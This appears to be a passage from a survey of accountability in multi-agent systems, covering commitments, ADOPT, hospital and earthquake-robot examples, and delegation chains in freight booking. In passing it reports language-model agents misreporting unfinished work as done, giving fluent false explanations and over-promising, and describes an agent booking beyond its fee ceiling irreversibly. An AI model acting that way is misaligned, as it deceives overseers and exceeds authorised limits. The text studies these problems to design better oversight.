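| Prohibition | One party forbids another to do something | The party that must refrain | The party that forbade it |
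| Power | One party enables another to change what the parties owe each other | The party that granted the power | The party that holds it |

If a factory owner authorises a client to visit a restricted site and a guard turns her away, the owner owes her an explanation, because an authorisation includes an assurance that she will be able to use it. An authorisation is therefore more than the absence of a prohibition.

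Powers concern changes to the norms themselves. A radiologist may empower a junior colleague to issue diagnoses after routine examinations, but not when she suspects a tumour. Standing to release a debtor is also a power. If a company has given a manager the power to release its assistant from promises and the assistant ignores a release, the manager can ask the company why.

### Transferring patients between departments

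Chopra and Singh apply these norms to other researchers' published observations at a hospital with 501 beds and about 50,000 emergency visits a year. The observations cover patients moving from the emergency department (Emergency) to an inpatient department (Neurosciences). A physician orders the transfer in the hospital's record software. An office called Inpatient Access then assigns a bed and notifies Neurosciences. After Neurosciences confirms the bed, Emergency sends a report on the patient and arranges the move.

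The observers found ten problems with this process. The table gives four of them, with the norms that Chopra and Singh proposed in 2021.

| Observed problem | Proposed norms | Who could demand an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients often arrived with incomplete laboratory work | Emergency commits to the patient to complete it; the hospital empowers staff to decline work beyond their capacity | The patient; staff who could not decline |
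| Patients waited for hours because the Neurosciences nurse was not ready to take the report | Neurosciences authorises Emergency to upload the report; Emergency commits to Neurosciences to upload it promptly | Emergency, if it could not upload; Neurosciences, if the report was late |
| Departments did not report free beds, in some cases to avoid an hour of work near a shift change | Neurosciences commits to the hospital to report each bed as soon as it is free | The hospital |
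| The record software did not alert nurses to transfer orders | The software's operator commits to the hospital to notify the departments | The hospital |

The choice of creditor determines who can demand an explanation, as the commitment about laboratory work shows. In the 2014 version, Emergency commits to the receiving departments that it will provide a complete patient report. In the 2021 version, it commits to the patient that it will complete the laboratory work. This treats her as a party in her own right and gives her standing to call Emergency to account, but she may not know that anything is wrong. The nurses in Neurosciences are more likely to notice that a result is missing, but they have no such standing under this commitment.

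Letting overworked staff decline assignments is fair to them, but it does not reduce what Emergency owes its patients. If enough nurses decline, Emergency will break its commitment. Emergency would be wise to ask for adequate staff before making the commitment, much as agents state what they need in the ADOPT protocol.

Uploading the report means that Emergency's nurse no longer has to wait for a colleague to be free. It doesn't ensure that anyone in Neurosciences reads the report, and none of the proposed norms specifically requires anyone there to do so. The commitment about free beds doesn't remove the hour of unwelcome work, and the hospital cannot demand an explanation for an empty bed it doesn't know about. Chopra and Singh mention that the hospital could also commit to demoting a charge nurse who fails to mark a clean bed as available. This would strengthen the incentive to report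 beds, but the hospital would still have to discover the hidden ones.

The commitment to send alerts seems most likely to work, because the operator can configure the software once. The others rely on busy people to change their daily habits.

Chopra and Singh analysed the redesign on paper and did not test it in the hospital. They acknowledge that nobody can force independent parties to meet their requirements, but they expect that explicit requirements would help people understand what others expect of them and analyse what goes wrong. In 2016 they also noted that modelling accountability does not change who holds power in an organisation. A patient with standing to question a hospital may still struggle to get an answer.

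### What happens after the question

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) agree that norms and commitments are important for accountability but argue that these capture only part of it. A norm can establish that the physician may question the laboratory, but Cranefield and Oren are more interested in the conversation that follows and what the parties learn from it.

The word "accountability" has so many meanings that the dispute could easily become verbal. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. They start from what they regard as a minimal consensus, which Thomas Schillemans drew from research on public accountability. It divides the process into three phases:

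1. **Information:** the account-giver reports what it did.
2. **Debate:** the account-taker asks further questions, and the account-giver justifies its conduct.
3. **Judgment:** the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides what should follow.

The possible remedies come from a list by Elizabeth Gibbons. Suppose the laboratory has lost a patient's sample. It could run the test again (redress) or pay her for the harm (compensation). The hospital could cancel the laboratory's contract (a sanction). The laboratory could also change how it labels samples to prevent another loss (a guarantee of non-repetition). Such a change may be sensible even if nobody was at fault. For example, a tribunal may recommend new safety rules after an accident even if the contractor followed all the existing ones.

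An account-taker must also decide whether to start the process. Cranefield and Oren describe a taxi driver who estimates that a trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes. A passenger who arrives after 25 minutes has no complaint, although a faster trip was possible. If the taxi arrives 31 minutes late, she could demand an explanation, but this may not be worth the trouble unless, for example, she has missed an expensive flight and might get compensation. If the driver had committed to arrive within 30 minutes, that would give her standing to call him to account, but she would still have to decide whether to do so.

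### Questioning the robots after an earthquake

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with a fictional relief operation. Several countries have sent robots and drones, which work under a human operator. A supply robot is heading to an area where a second robot is rescuing casualties. The supply robot would block the rescue, so it takes another route that takes an hour longer. On that route it meets an obstacle that is not on the map. Clearing it takes several more hours, during which the condition of the wounded gets much worse.

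The operator asks the supply robot to account for its delay, and the robot sends its planned path. The operator asks why it did not go directly. The supply robot replies that the rescue robot was in the way, and the rescue robot confirms that it was on a high-priority rescue. The operator accepts this and asks about the rest of the delay, which the unmapped obstacle caused. The operator then asks why the supply robot did not request a special mapping flight. Its rules allow one only if the mission's priority is above 5 and the latest map is at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old.

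The operator decides that this rule is wrong for earthquakes, where the ground can change quickly, and lowers the limit from a day to an hour. He also sends a large drone with the urgent supplies and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance for a week so that they can fly more often.

The next day is very cold, and a mapping drone crashes because its battery check did not allow for temperature. It probably came from a country with a warm climate. The operator makes every drone use a better check, although perhaps only those from warm countries needed it. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working for lack of maintenance. The operator's supervisor calls him to account and finds that he never consulted a technician. The supervisor adds a rule that operators must consult one before they reduce maintenance.

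The scenario shows why checking compliance may not be enough. The supply robot followed its mapping rule, so a search for violations of that rule would have found nothing. The operator discovered the problem by continuing to ask why. An account-taker can also choose a bad remedy, as when the order to postpone maintenance grounded the drones the operator wanted to use more. Because the scenario is invented, it is not evidence that questioning robots would improve a real relief operation.

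### How much a commitment can absorb

Commitments can cover most of the information phase, as two of the critics have themselves recognised. Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents* (2018), define the duty to answer as a conditional obligation and remark that a commitment could also express it. The commitment would look like this:

C(account-giver, account-taker, the account-taker asks a question within the agreed scope, the account-giver sends a valid reply in time)

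The parties agree on which questions are allowed, how far back they may go and how long the account-giver has to reply. A valid reply must follow from the full history of the account-giver's reasoning over the period the questions may cover. It must include reasons without which the rest of the history would not support the answer. The supply robot's last reply is valid if it gives both the mapping rule and the age of the map, because without them its history would not explain why it requested no flight. If the history contains no answer, the robot may say so.

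Cranefield and colleagues judge a reply against the agent's actual reasoning, not the records it chose to keep, so an agent cannot make "no answer" valid by deleting its log. But the account-taker may be unable to detect the deletion. The definition suits agents that reason with explicit goals and plans, because their history is a set of facts that a program can search. An agent that runs on a language model can produce a fluent explanation whether or not it is true. A false explanation violates a dialectical commitment, but someone still has to detect the violation.

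A commitment to explain is separate from the commitment to do the work. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in multi-agent organizations*, define an accountability agreement that has the same four parts as a commitment, except that the account-giver promises only to explain u, not to bring it about. They add that a right to ask and a duty to answer are not enough. In their example, a customer who has ordered bread may ask Harold, the bakery's owner, about the whole baking process. If his employees do the baking and report nothing to him, he has a duty to answer but lacks the information to do so. This resembles the problem of unsafe commitments, because Harold can safely promise an explanation only if his employees have promised to keep him informed.

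Debate is harder to express as commitments. The commitment to reply could require the supply robot to answer each new question, but it could not specify what the operator should ask next or when the operator should be satisfied. A robot could also meet the definition of a valid reply by sending far more data than a person can read. Cranefield and Oren want the two sides to work together towards a useful level of detail. They find the agreements of Baldoni and colleagues practical for the information phase but too limited for open systems, where one prearranged kind of account may not be enough. This is the best part of their case, but they have no model of the debate either, and they list the design of such dialogues as an open research problem.

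Commitments can provide for some remedies in advance. In Azorus, a seller that fails to ship owes compensation, in the form of a refund, under a second commitment. The parties only have to make sure that the seller owes an explanation as well as the refund. They can also name a judge and commit to accept the verdict, but the judge will still have to decide which excuses are good enough.

Changing a rule requires a power, which Chopra and Singh include among their norms. If the operator has the power to revise the robots' rules, his new limit for maps is binding. Once someone has thought of a rule, it may also be easy to write as a commitment. The supervisor's rule about maintenance could be:

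C(operator, supervisor, reduce, consult · reduce)

The operator must consult a technician before reducing maintenance. This rule has the same form as the chair's commitment to let members speak after they ask, but the supervisor could not have learned from the notation that the rule was needed.

Chopra and Singh do not expect the notation to do this. In their 2018 example, adapted from one by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a company uses an algorithm to approve mortgages. The algorithm does not use race as a criterion, but it turns down creditworthy black applicants. A regulator calls the company to account, finds that it has broken no rule and was not negligent, and clears it. The regulator may then change the lending rules and require companies to monitor their results and report them every quarter. Chopra and Singh call this process governance. They want software to support it with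 tools such as those for argument and voting, but they do not reduce it to commitments.

The two sides disagree less than the objection suggests. Both want explanations to lead to better rules, and neither has worked out in detail how the discussion should produce them. They differ more over who should take part. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to give and demand accounts themselves, as the robots do. For Chopra and Singh, the robots could deliver the explanations, but the people or organisations behind the robots would be accountable. On their view, when the drone fell in the cold, the operator would also have had to question the country that sent it.

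## Agreeing on goals and provisions before accepting accountability

An agent that has to explain a failure should at least have had the chance to refuse the job. In many agent organisations it never gets that chance. Baldoni and colleagues showed this in 2018 with an example from JaCaMo, a popular platform for programming groups of agents. Giacomo wants a house built and hires companies for roles such as plumber. After work has started, he decides he also wants air conditioning and assigns the installation to the plumber.

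JaCaMo permits this because it keeps roles separate from goals, so a group can receive new goals after its members have taken their roles. The software sends the plumbing company an obligation to install air conditioning. The company has no plan for this, so the goal fails.

The company violated an obligation that it could not have foreseen when it took the role. Giacomo seems more to blame because he assigned the job without asking the company, although JaCaMo provided no way for him to ask or for the company to answer.

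### Five principles

Baldoni and colleagues propose five principles for organisations in which an investigator can work out who is accountable. They regard all five as necessary but not sufficient.

| Principle | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents deal with one another inside a single organisation | The same act can deserve praise in one setting and blame in another, and a boundary limits how far an investigator must search for causes |
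| 2. An agent joins only by taking a role that the organisation defines | The role gives the agent's actions a known meaning |
| 3. The agent knows the powers that come with a role before taking it | An agent should not answer for effects it could not know about |
| 4. An agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted | Only the agent can tell whether it is able to achieve them |
| 5. An agent may name the provisions it needs, and the organisation may accept or reject them | Success often depends on things the agent does not control |

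The last two principles matter most for Giacomo's problem. They require him to ask the company whether it can install air conditioning. The honest answer may be "yes, if the walls are up", which makes the walls a provision. By naming this provision, the company separates what it undertakes to do from what it needs someone else to do. The chair of the meeting made her promise safe in a similar way, by moving the members' part into the antecedent.

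Refusals are also useful because if every agent turns down a goal, the organisation learns, before relying on any of them, that its members cannot achieve it.

### The ADOPT protocol

ADOPT (accountability-driven organization programming technique) turns these principles into an exchange of messages. The organisation is a party like any other, so it and its agents can have obligations to each other.

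In the first phase, an agent takes on a role. The organisation announces the role and its powers, and the agent either declines or proposes itself. A proposal creates C1, and successful adoption of the role creates one C2 for each power:

C1 = C(agent, organisation, the organisation accepts the agent, the agent creates C2 for every power of the role)

C2 = C(agent, organisation, the agent commits to someone to use the power, the agent uses it)

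Because of C2, an agent that promises a colleague to use one of its powers also owes this to the organisation.

The second phase begins when the organisation wants a goal achieved. It asks the agent, which may refuse outright or name its provisions. If the negotiation succeeds, it produces three more commitments:

C3 = C(agent, organisation, the organisation accepts the provisions and requests the goal, the agent agrees to pursue it)

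C4 = C(organisation, agent, the organisation requests the goal and the agent agrees, the organisation reports that the provisions are in place)

C5 = C(agent, organisation, the organisation reports that the provisions are in place, the agent reports that it has achieved the goal)

| | What creates it | What detaches it | What discharges it | What violates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The agent proposes itself for the role | The organisation accepts | The agent reports that it has adopted the role | The agent reports that it could not |
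| C2 | The agent reports that it has adopted the role | The agent commits to someone to use the power | The agent uses the power | The agent fails to use it |
| C3 | The agent names its provisions | The organisation accepts them and requests the goal | The agent agrees | The agent refuses |
| C4 | The organisation accepts the provisions | The organisation requests the goal and the agent agrees | The organisation reports the provisions in place | The organisation reports that it could not supply them |
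| C5 | The agent agrees | The organisation reports the provisions in place | The agent reports success | The agent reports failure |

If the organisation rejects the provisions, it releases the agent from C3. If it accepts them but cannot supply them, C5 expires and the agent owes nothing. An agent that needs no provisions names a condition that is always true.

Accepting provisions and requesting the goal are separate steps because the organisation may plan a job long before it wants it done. Provisions can also be expensive, so the organisation does not have to supply them until the agent has finally agreed. The delay is riskier for the agent. If the company loses its only air-conditioning engineer after naming its provisions but before receiving the request, it violates C3 by refusing. It could protect itself by adding a provision that the request must arrive within a set period, such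 as thirty days.

A more serious weakness is that C4 and C5 concern reports. An agent can discharge C5 by falsely reporting success. It can also stay silent without violating C5, because the protocol sets no deadline. This matters for language-model agents, which often report unfinished work as done. The parties would need to add a deadline and treat each report as a dialectical commitment, so that a false report is a violation.

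### What the model checking covered

Baldoni and colleagues express the properties they want from ADOPT in CTLC, a logic of branching futures with an operator for commitments. CTLC formulas can be translated for MCMAS, a program that checks whether a model satisfies a formula. The paper gives several of the formulas and explains informally why they hold, but omits the details of the translation.

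The first three principles need no search, since an agent cannot create C1 and C2 without an organisation, a role and a list of powers. For the other two, the paper relies on a formula meant to show that the parties can always resolve a commitment once it exists:

AF EF(created → CC(i, j, ψ, φ))

AF means "on every path, sooner or later", EF means "on some path, now or later", and CC is the conditional commitment. This formula is too weak because it already holds at the start of any such protocol. Before anyone has created the commitment, "created" is false, so the implication is true. The paper's test for safety, which here means never reaching a bad state, only negates the same formula, so it adds nothing.

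In another, more informative formula, whenever the organisation has accepted an agent, there is some continuation in which the agent takes on the role's commitments. The message diagrams also reasonably support the informal argument that the creditor always has a chance to release or detach a commitment, and that the debtor of a detached commitment always has a message that discharges it. This establishes that agents are able to complete the protocol, but does not guarantee that they will.

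### Back to the house

To implement ADOPT, Baldoni and colleagues added a shared object called the AccountabilityBoard to JaCaMo and left the platform's existing organisational components unchanged. Agents make and answer proposals through the board, which keeps a public record of each step. If Giacomo adds a new set of goals to the group, its members have to adopt their roles again before they gain the powers that go with those goals.

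When Giacomo now asks for air conditioning, the company can refuse or ask that the walls be built first. He accepts this condition because his plan already puts the walls before the air conditioning. He violates C4 if the walls are never built, and the company violates C5 if they are built but it doesn't install the air conditioning.

Giacomo's program reports a provision as soon as he believes that it holds, so the board can record C4 as discharged when his belief is mistaken. The board also uses the same operation for two kinds of refusal. An agent may turn down a goal at the outset, but refusing after the organisation has accepted the provisions violates C3. An investigator can tell the two apart by checking whether the board also shows accepted provisions.

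ADOPT does not conduct the investigation itself. Baldoni and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts could, by answering questions in rounds until they agree.

### The painter and the bricklayer

Carol hires Alice, a painter, and Bob, a bricklayer, to renovate a room with old walls. Bob will repair the walls with spackle, a filler, and then Alice will paint them white. Nobody tells Bob what colour of spackle to use, and he has an open tin of a new dark kind, so he uses that. Alice now needs twice as much paint as she had estimated.

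Baldoni and colleagues use this story to show how hard it is to assign accountability, but they do not apply ADOPT to it. In the two runs below, Carol acts as the organisation.

Suppose Alice's only provision is that someone has spackled the walls. Carol accepts this and requests the painting, and Alice agrees. When Bob finishes, Carol truthfully reports that the walls are ready. Her report discharges C4 and detaches C5, so Alice owes Carol white walls at the agreed price. Neither Carol nor Bob has violated anything, but Alice must either buy the extra paint and lose money to keep her commitment, or give up and violate C5.

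Suppose Alice asks for *white* spackled walls and Carol accepts. After Bob has used the dark spackle, Carol cannot truthfully report that the provision is in place. If she reports that she could not supply it, she violates C4, and Alice's C5 expires.

Carol may feel this is unfair, because she did not choose the spackle. But she accepted the provision and was the one dealing with Bob. She could have made white spackle part of his goal, in which case he would have violated C5 towards her. She may still be able to fix the problem, because C4 has no deadline. If she pays Bob to cover the dark spackle with a white coat, she can report the provision and hold Alice to the original price.

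| | Alice asks for spackled walls | Alice asks for white walls, but Carol does not tell Bob | Alice asks for white walls, and Carol makes them part of Bob's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol's C4 towards Alice | Discharged | Violated | Violated |
| Alice's C5 towards Carol | Violated if she gives up, discharged at a loss if she paints | Expired | Expired |
| Bob's C5 towards Carol | Discharged | Discharged | Violated |

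The table assumes that Carol leaves the walls dark. The provision then moves the problem from Alice to Carol, although Bob caused it every time.

### Accepting an impossible goal

Suppose the wiring in Giacomo's house cannot power an air conditioner. The company hired to install one asks only for walls as its provision, Giacomo has them built, and the installation fails. Baldoni and colleagues conclude that the company is accountable, because by stating its provisions it declared that the goal was achievable when it was not.

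This rule makes sense because, if impossibility were always an excuse, agents could accept any goal without risk. But it seems to conflict with another claim in the same paper, that an agent is accountable only for what it controls, since no agent controls an impossible outcome.

The conflict disappears if the company is accountable for its declaration instead of for the missing air conditioning. By asking only for walls, the company in effect vouched that it needed nothing else, and it could have inspected the wiring first. If Giacomo knew about the wiring and kept quiet, the company still owes an explanation, but most people would put much of the blame on him. ADOPT does not record what he knew.

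An explanation can also reduce the consequences for the company. Cranefield and Oren note that accountability lets an agent point to mitigating circumstances and so avoid the consequences of events outside its control. For example, the company might explain that the wiring was behind a wall and looked normal from the outside.

The ruling also assumes that agents know what they can do. Baldoni and colleagues expect such an agent not to promise what it cannot achieve, but the language-model agents in *Empty Commitments* often did. A chatbot that agrees to send a reminder without asking for a scheduler has named insufficient provisions. Making its operator accountable gives the operator a reason to fix the chatbot, but the user still gets no reminder. An organisation that uses such agents should check their tools itself before accepting their word that they need no provisions.

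### The first agent to fail

Baldoni and colleagues also hold that when goals depend on one another, the first agent to leave its goal incomplete is accountable for that goal and for every later goal that remains incomplete as a result. For example, if the bricklayer never builds Giacomo's walls, the company cannot install the air conditioning and an electrician cannot test it. The bricklayer is then accountable for all three goals, rather than the company or the electrician, who never had a chance to start.

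An earlier paper by the same group provides a standard for testing the rule. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, in *Computational Accountability*, require a system to place blame with all the faulty agents and only with them. The first-to-fail rule can break both halves of this requirement:

- **It can blame an agent that is not at fault.** Suppose the bricklayer's provision was a delivery of bricks, and Giacomo never ordered them. The bricklayer is the first agent not to finish, but its C5 has expired and Giacomo has violated C4.
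- **It can miss an agent that is at fault.** Suppose the company had sent its only crew to another site and would have missed the date even with the walls up. The rule assigns the whole failure to the bricklayer.

Looking for the first violated commitment instead of the first unfinished goal would solve the problem with the bricks, but not the one with the crew.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with the fourth principle, since the bricklayer accepted accountability for the walls but not for the air conditioning. Baldoni and colleagues could reply that an agent answers for consequences that follow from its known place in the sequence, and an agent in JaCaMo can look at the plan. Still, a bricklayer paid for one wall might reasonably refuse to answer for everything that comes after it.

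ADOPT's own commitments handle the case better than the rule does. The company named the walls as a provision, so Giacomo has to explain their absence to the company, and the bricklayer has to explain it to Giacomo. When they agree on the job, Giacomo and the bricklayer can separately settle how much of the total loss the bricklayer should pay.

### Conditions that nobody thought to mention

Alice had little reason to ask for white walls, because most bricklayers use white spackle. Baldoni and colleagues acknowledge that people presume stable conditions without stating them. Nobody could list all of these conditions, and an agent that tried would make hiring it tedious.

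Alice would do better to describe the effect she cares about, such as walls that need no more than two coats. This provision covers dark spackle. It also covers an older version of the story in *Computational Accountability*, where Ted wins a painting job from Jim, and Bill, a rival who lost out, paints the walls black during the night. Bill has no role in the organisation or commitment to anyone there, so a system that looks only at the agents inside it cannot identify him. With the two-coat provision, Jim violates C4 unless he has the walls restored, and it is up to him to pursue Bill by other means.

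An organisation can also decide in advance who bears certain risks. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, describes a hypothetical agent that checks payments against a list of sanctioned companies. When the list becomes corrupted, the agent's approval rate for one group of companies rises from 89.2% to 94%, and a monitor detects the change. The agent keeps its deposit because the penalty rules do not treat corrupted data from a provider as a failure of the agent's reasoning. Under the ruling on insufficient provisions, the agent might be accountable for not having asked for accurate data. The default rule seems better here, since every agent that checks sanctions needs accurate data and it would be pointless for each to ask.

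### When the organisation can refuse

The fifth principle lets an agent ask for provisions, but the organisation can refuse. If Carol has ten painters to choose from, she can reject Alice's request for white walls and hire a painter who asks for nothing. That painter then bears the risk of dark spackle. Competition may therefore favour agents that ask for too few provisions, and the ruling on impossible goals makes those agents accountable.

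The AccountabilityBoard offers some protection because it records rejected provisions. If Alice asks for white walls, is refused, and later takes the job without them because she needs the money, an investigator can see that Carol knew of the risk. Whether this helps Alice depends on who investigates. Baldoni and colleagues mention that in the house example the investigator could be Giacomo, who is the debtor of C4 and so would be judging his own conduct. It would be fairer to appoint an investigator who is not a party to the agreement.

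### Using reports of failure to recover

The same group later focused more on recovering from failures than on deciding who was at fault. Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio's *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations* (2019) points out that when an agent fails to meet an obligation, the organisational part of JaCaMo keeps sending it the same obligation. This achieves nothing if the cause lies outside the agent's control. They also argue that a creditor may complain about a violated commitment but cannot require an explanation, whereas Chopra and Singh treat a commitment as giving the creditor the right to one.

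Punishment does not help much either. *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that cannot deliver a parcel because a fallen tree blocks the only road. The agent that discovers a problem often cannot solve it. An accountability agreement gets the information to the agent that could, which often does not know about the problem.

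The paper uses residuation to define recovery. Take a simplified yoghurt factory in which a machine fills a cup and another puts on a lid, so the plan is "fill · lid". If the lids run out after the cup is full, what remains of the plan is 0. The designer can add an alternative that begins with exactly this failure:

(fill · lid) ∨ (fill · no lid · reorder)

After "fill" and "no lid", the first option is 0 and the second has become "reorder". Once the supervisor orders more lids, the formula becomes ⊤ and the process ends in an acceptable state, though without a finished yoghurt.

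This works only if the supervisor learns about the lids. The 2022 paper by Baldoni and colleagues proves that the necessary report is available to whoever is in charge of recovery if each step has a responsible agent and a chain of agreements links those agents to the one in charge. The proof shows only that the right channels exist, so an agent can still break its agreement and report nothing.

The account-taker also keeps the right to ask questions after receiving an answer. An agreement is inactive until its condition holds, when it becomes ready. A question changes it to engaged, and an answer returns it to ready.

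Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021), in *Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS*, programmed this kind of recovery for a simulated factory cell that forges metal plates. When a supplier announces a delay, a robot asks the feed belt how many plates are left. If there are ten or fewer, the robot must slow production. It is programmed to run the cell at 70% of full speed if five to ten plates remain and at 30% if two to four remain, and to stop it if there are one or none. The feed belt is not at fault, but its answer prevents a sudden halt. In another case, the press slows down because a person is nearby, and the robot asks for the person's position so that it can stop the press if necessary.

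All these recoveries deal with problems the designer anticipated. A recovery can itself fail and need its own recovery, but the designer has to stop adding recoveries at some point.

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a design for organisations of AI agents, adds a way to contain damage before anyone knows its cause. When a piece of work is found to be contaminated, everything built on it becomes "unverified" and stops spreading through the organisation. Agents can then start again from a clean state, return the task to a shared board or undo whatever is reversible. Like the first-to-fail rule, this traces the work that depends on a failure, but it does so to limit the harm rather than to decide who is accountable for it. The design also includes acceptance tests for finished work. A test that checked colour could have caught Bob's dark spackle before Alice arrived.

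## Who answers when a task is passed down a chain of agents

In ADOPT, every job is between one agent and one organisation, but agents from different companies often share no organisation. One agent accepts a task and hands part of it to a second, which hands part of that to a third. The agent that does the work may never have dealt with the party that wanted it done.

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose a neutral service that decides whether an AI agent did what it undertook to do before a payment becomes final. One of their examples comes from freight. A logistics agent, the orchestrator, has to book capacity without going over a fee ceiling. It asks a broker agent to find the capacity, and the broker asks a carrier agent to make the booking. The carrier reserves a slot at a port and agrees to fees above the ceiling. The reservation is practically irreversible, and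 the payment goes through. The port supplied exactly what it had agreed to supply, so nobody has a complaint against it.

Suppose a company, the shipper, set the ceiling at $10,000 and the carrier agreed to $13,000. Somebody should answer to the shipper for the extra $3,000.

### Who knew about the ceiling

The example leaves open whether the orchestrator told the broker about the ceiling, and whether the broker told the carrier. Suppose first that each agent made a commitment to the party that gave it the job:

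C(orchestrator, shipper, ⊤, slot for at most $10,000)

C(broker, orchestrator, ⊤, slot for at most $10,000)

C(carrier, broker, ⊤, slot for at most $10,000)

The $13,000 booking makes a booking within the ceiling impossible, so it violates all three commitments at once. If an agent left out the ceiling when it passed on the job, the next agent was committed only to booking a slot, which it did.

| Who knew about the ceiling | Orchestrator's commitment to the shipper | Broker's commitment to the orchestrator | Carrier's commitment to the broker |
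|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Orchestrator and broker | Violated | Violated | Discharged |
| Only the orchestrator | Violated | Discharged | Discharged |

The shipper can hold the orchestrator accountable in every case. How far the orchestrator can pass the complaint on depends on what each agent told the next. In the last row, the orchestrator cannot pass the complaint on, because it promised a price that nobody had promised to it.

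### Five rules for one booking

Not everyone agrees that the orchestrator should be the one to answer. The table applies five rules to the version of the case where all three agents knew about the ceiling.

| Rule | Who answers to the shipper | What the carrier faces |
|---|---|---|
| The delegator keeps its responsibility | The orchestrator | A complaint from the broker |
| Responsibility moves with the task | The carrier | A complaint from the shipper |
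| Whoever relies on a promise bears the risk | Nobody, because the shipper chose to rely on the chain | Less trust in future |
| An intermediary takes full liability or stops | The intermediary, if it went ahead | Whatever it agreed with the intermediary |
| Each agent's record reflects its work and its choice of delegatee | The rule leaves this open | A mark on its record |

### The delegator keeps its responsibility

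Commitments lead to this rule by default. When the orchestrator hired the broker, the broker became committed to the orchestrator, but the orchestrator remained committed to the shipper. Only the shipper, or someone else with standing to release the orchestrator, could end that second commitment.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose the same rule for markets in which AI agents hire one another. Agents "cannot absolve themselves of accountability by blaming subcontractors". The shipper would hold the orchestrator liable, the orchestrator the broker, and the broker the carrier, each under a separate agreement. The reason is largely practical, as the shipper has no contract with the carrier and may not know it exists. Brokers often prefer to hide their suppliers from clients.

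Monitoring follows the same route. The broker watches the carrier and sends the orchestrator a signed report on the carrier's work. The orchestrator must then judge how well the broker checks that work, perhaps by asking whether an independent body has certified the broker's methods. If the broker reported only "slot reserved", the report would pass up the chain without anyone noticing the overcharge.

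This rule gives every delegator a reason to choose carefully and to pass on every condition, but it can be hard on intermediaries. The broker may earn only a small commission and still owe the orchestrator $3,000 for the carrier's mistake, and it cannot recover the money if the carrier's operator has gone out of business. This seems acceptable because the broker, not the shipper, chose that carrier.

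### Responsibility moves with the task

In Norman and Reed's logic of delegation, as van der Hoek and colleagues describe it, agents delegate responsibility rather than control. In the simplest version, responsibility passes from the delegator to the delegatee when the delegatee takes the task. The carrier would then answer for the overcharge, which has some appeal because the carrier agreed to the fee and could have refused it.

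Under the logic, if the carrier had booked within the ceiling, the orchestrator would also count as having seen to the booking. This inference covers only successes, so it does not settle who answers for a failure. But it would be odd for the orchestrator to share the credit for a success and have no responsibility for a failure.

A more serious objection is that delegators could shed responsibility whenever they liked. An orchestrator that expected trouble could choose a carrier whose operator has no money, and the shipper could then claim only against that operator, a stranger.

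This objection doesn't apply if the shipper agrees to release the orchestrator and accept the carrier's commitment instead, because responsibility has then moved to the carrier. This also suggests how to reconcile Singh's two descriptions of delegation, one of which seems to free the original debtor while the other keeps it "ultimately responsible". The original debtor remains responsible unless the creditor releases it.

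*Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) uses an international standard for describing organisations and their software, in which an obligation is a token called a "burden". One agent can hand the token to another, and the system records every handover. The carrier would hold the burden of staying under the ceiling, and the records would lead back through the broker and the orchestrator to the people or companies behind them.

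### Relying on a promise at one's own risk

Mark Burgess introduced promise theory in 2004 for software that manages data centres. Like the work on commitments, it starts from agents that nobody can command. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) explains its basic rule, that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. The broker therefore cannot promise that the carrier will stay under the ceiling. It can promise to supply a cheap enough slot *if* the carrier supplies one, but it must also have accepted the carrier's offer and tell the orchestrator that it has. Commitments are less restricted, so a physician may guarantee a test that only a laboratory can run.

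Burgess derives the Downstream Principle from this rule. "Downstream" means on the receiving end of a promise. Instructions reach the carrier last, but the service starts with the carrier and passes through the broker and orchestrator to the shipper, which is farthest downstream. A receiver can refuse what a provider offers or use several providers, so it has the final say over the outcome and "only has its own policy to blame" if a provider lets it down.

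The principle is good advice for debtors. An orchestrator that promises a price without securing one from the broker has made an unsafe commitment and should have planned better. But a spare provider is little help when a purchase is irreversible, because a second carrier cannot undo the first one's booking. If both bookings go ahead, the shipper pays for two slots.

Trusting someone unwisely also doesn't cancel their obligation. Someone who lends a bicycle to an unreliable friend may be foolish, but the friend still has to return it. Burgess leaves room for this by treating moral responsibility as a separate human judgement that only norms or laws can make formal.

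*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) applies the principle in a way that spreads responsibility more widely. Because requests also have receivers, a language model is responsible for accepting a prompt, and the agent that uses the model is responsible for acting on its reply. In the freight case, the carrier would be responsible for accepting the port's fee, the broker for accepting the carrier's booking, and the orchestrator for accepting the broker's result. This is more plausible than holding only the shipper responsible, but it does not show how much of the $3,000 each should repay.

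### Stopping before an irreversible step

In a long chain, the user cannot reasonably inspect every agent at the far end. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" to keep responsibility from getting lost. These are points, specified by contract in advance, at which an agent must do one of two things:

- accept full liability for everything that the agents after it do, in effect insuring the user against their failures; or
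- stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

They want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo. In the freight case, a sensible place for one is just before the broker lets the carrier reserve the slot. The broker would then have to either cover any overcharge itself or ask the shipper to approve $13,000. The shipper might well agree if its goods are urgent.

A firebreak can therefore prevent a loss, whereas most of the other rules only decide who bears it afterwards. But it causes delay, and another customer may take the slot while the shipper decides. Frequent requests may also lead people to approve them without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues warn against turning such a person into a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone who takes the blame for a system without having had meaningful control over it.

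An agent also needs to recognise when to stop. A carrier that does not know about the ceiling would see $13,000 as an ordinary fee. Irreversibility is a better trigger than price, because the carrier can recognise an irreversible step without knowing the shipper's limits. Accepting liability means little if the agent's operator cannot pay. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents put down a deposit before they start work.

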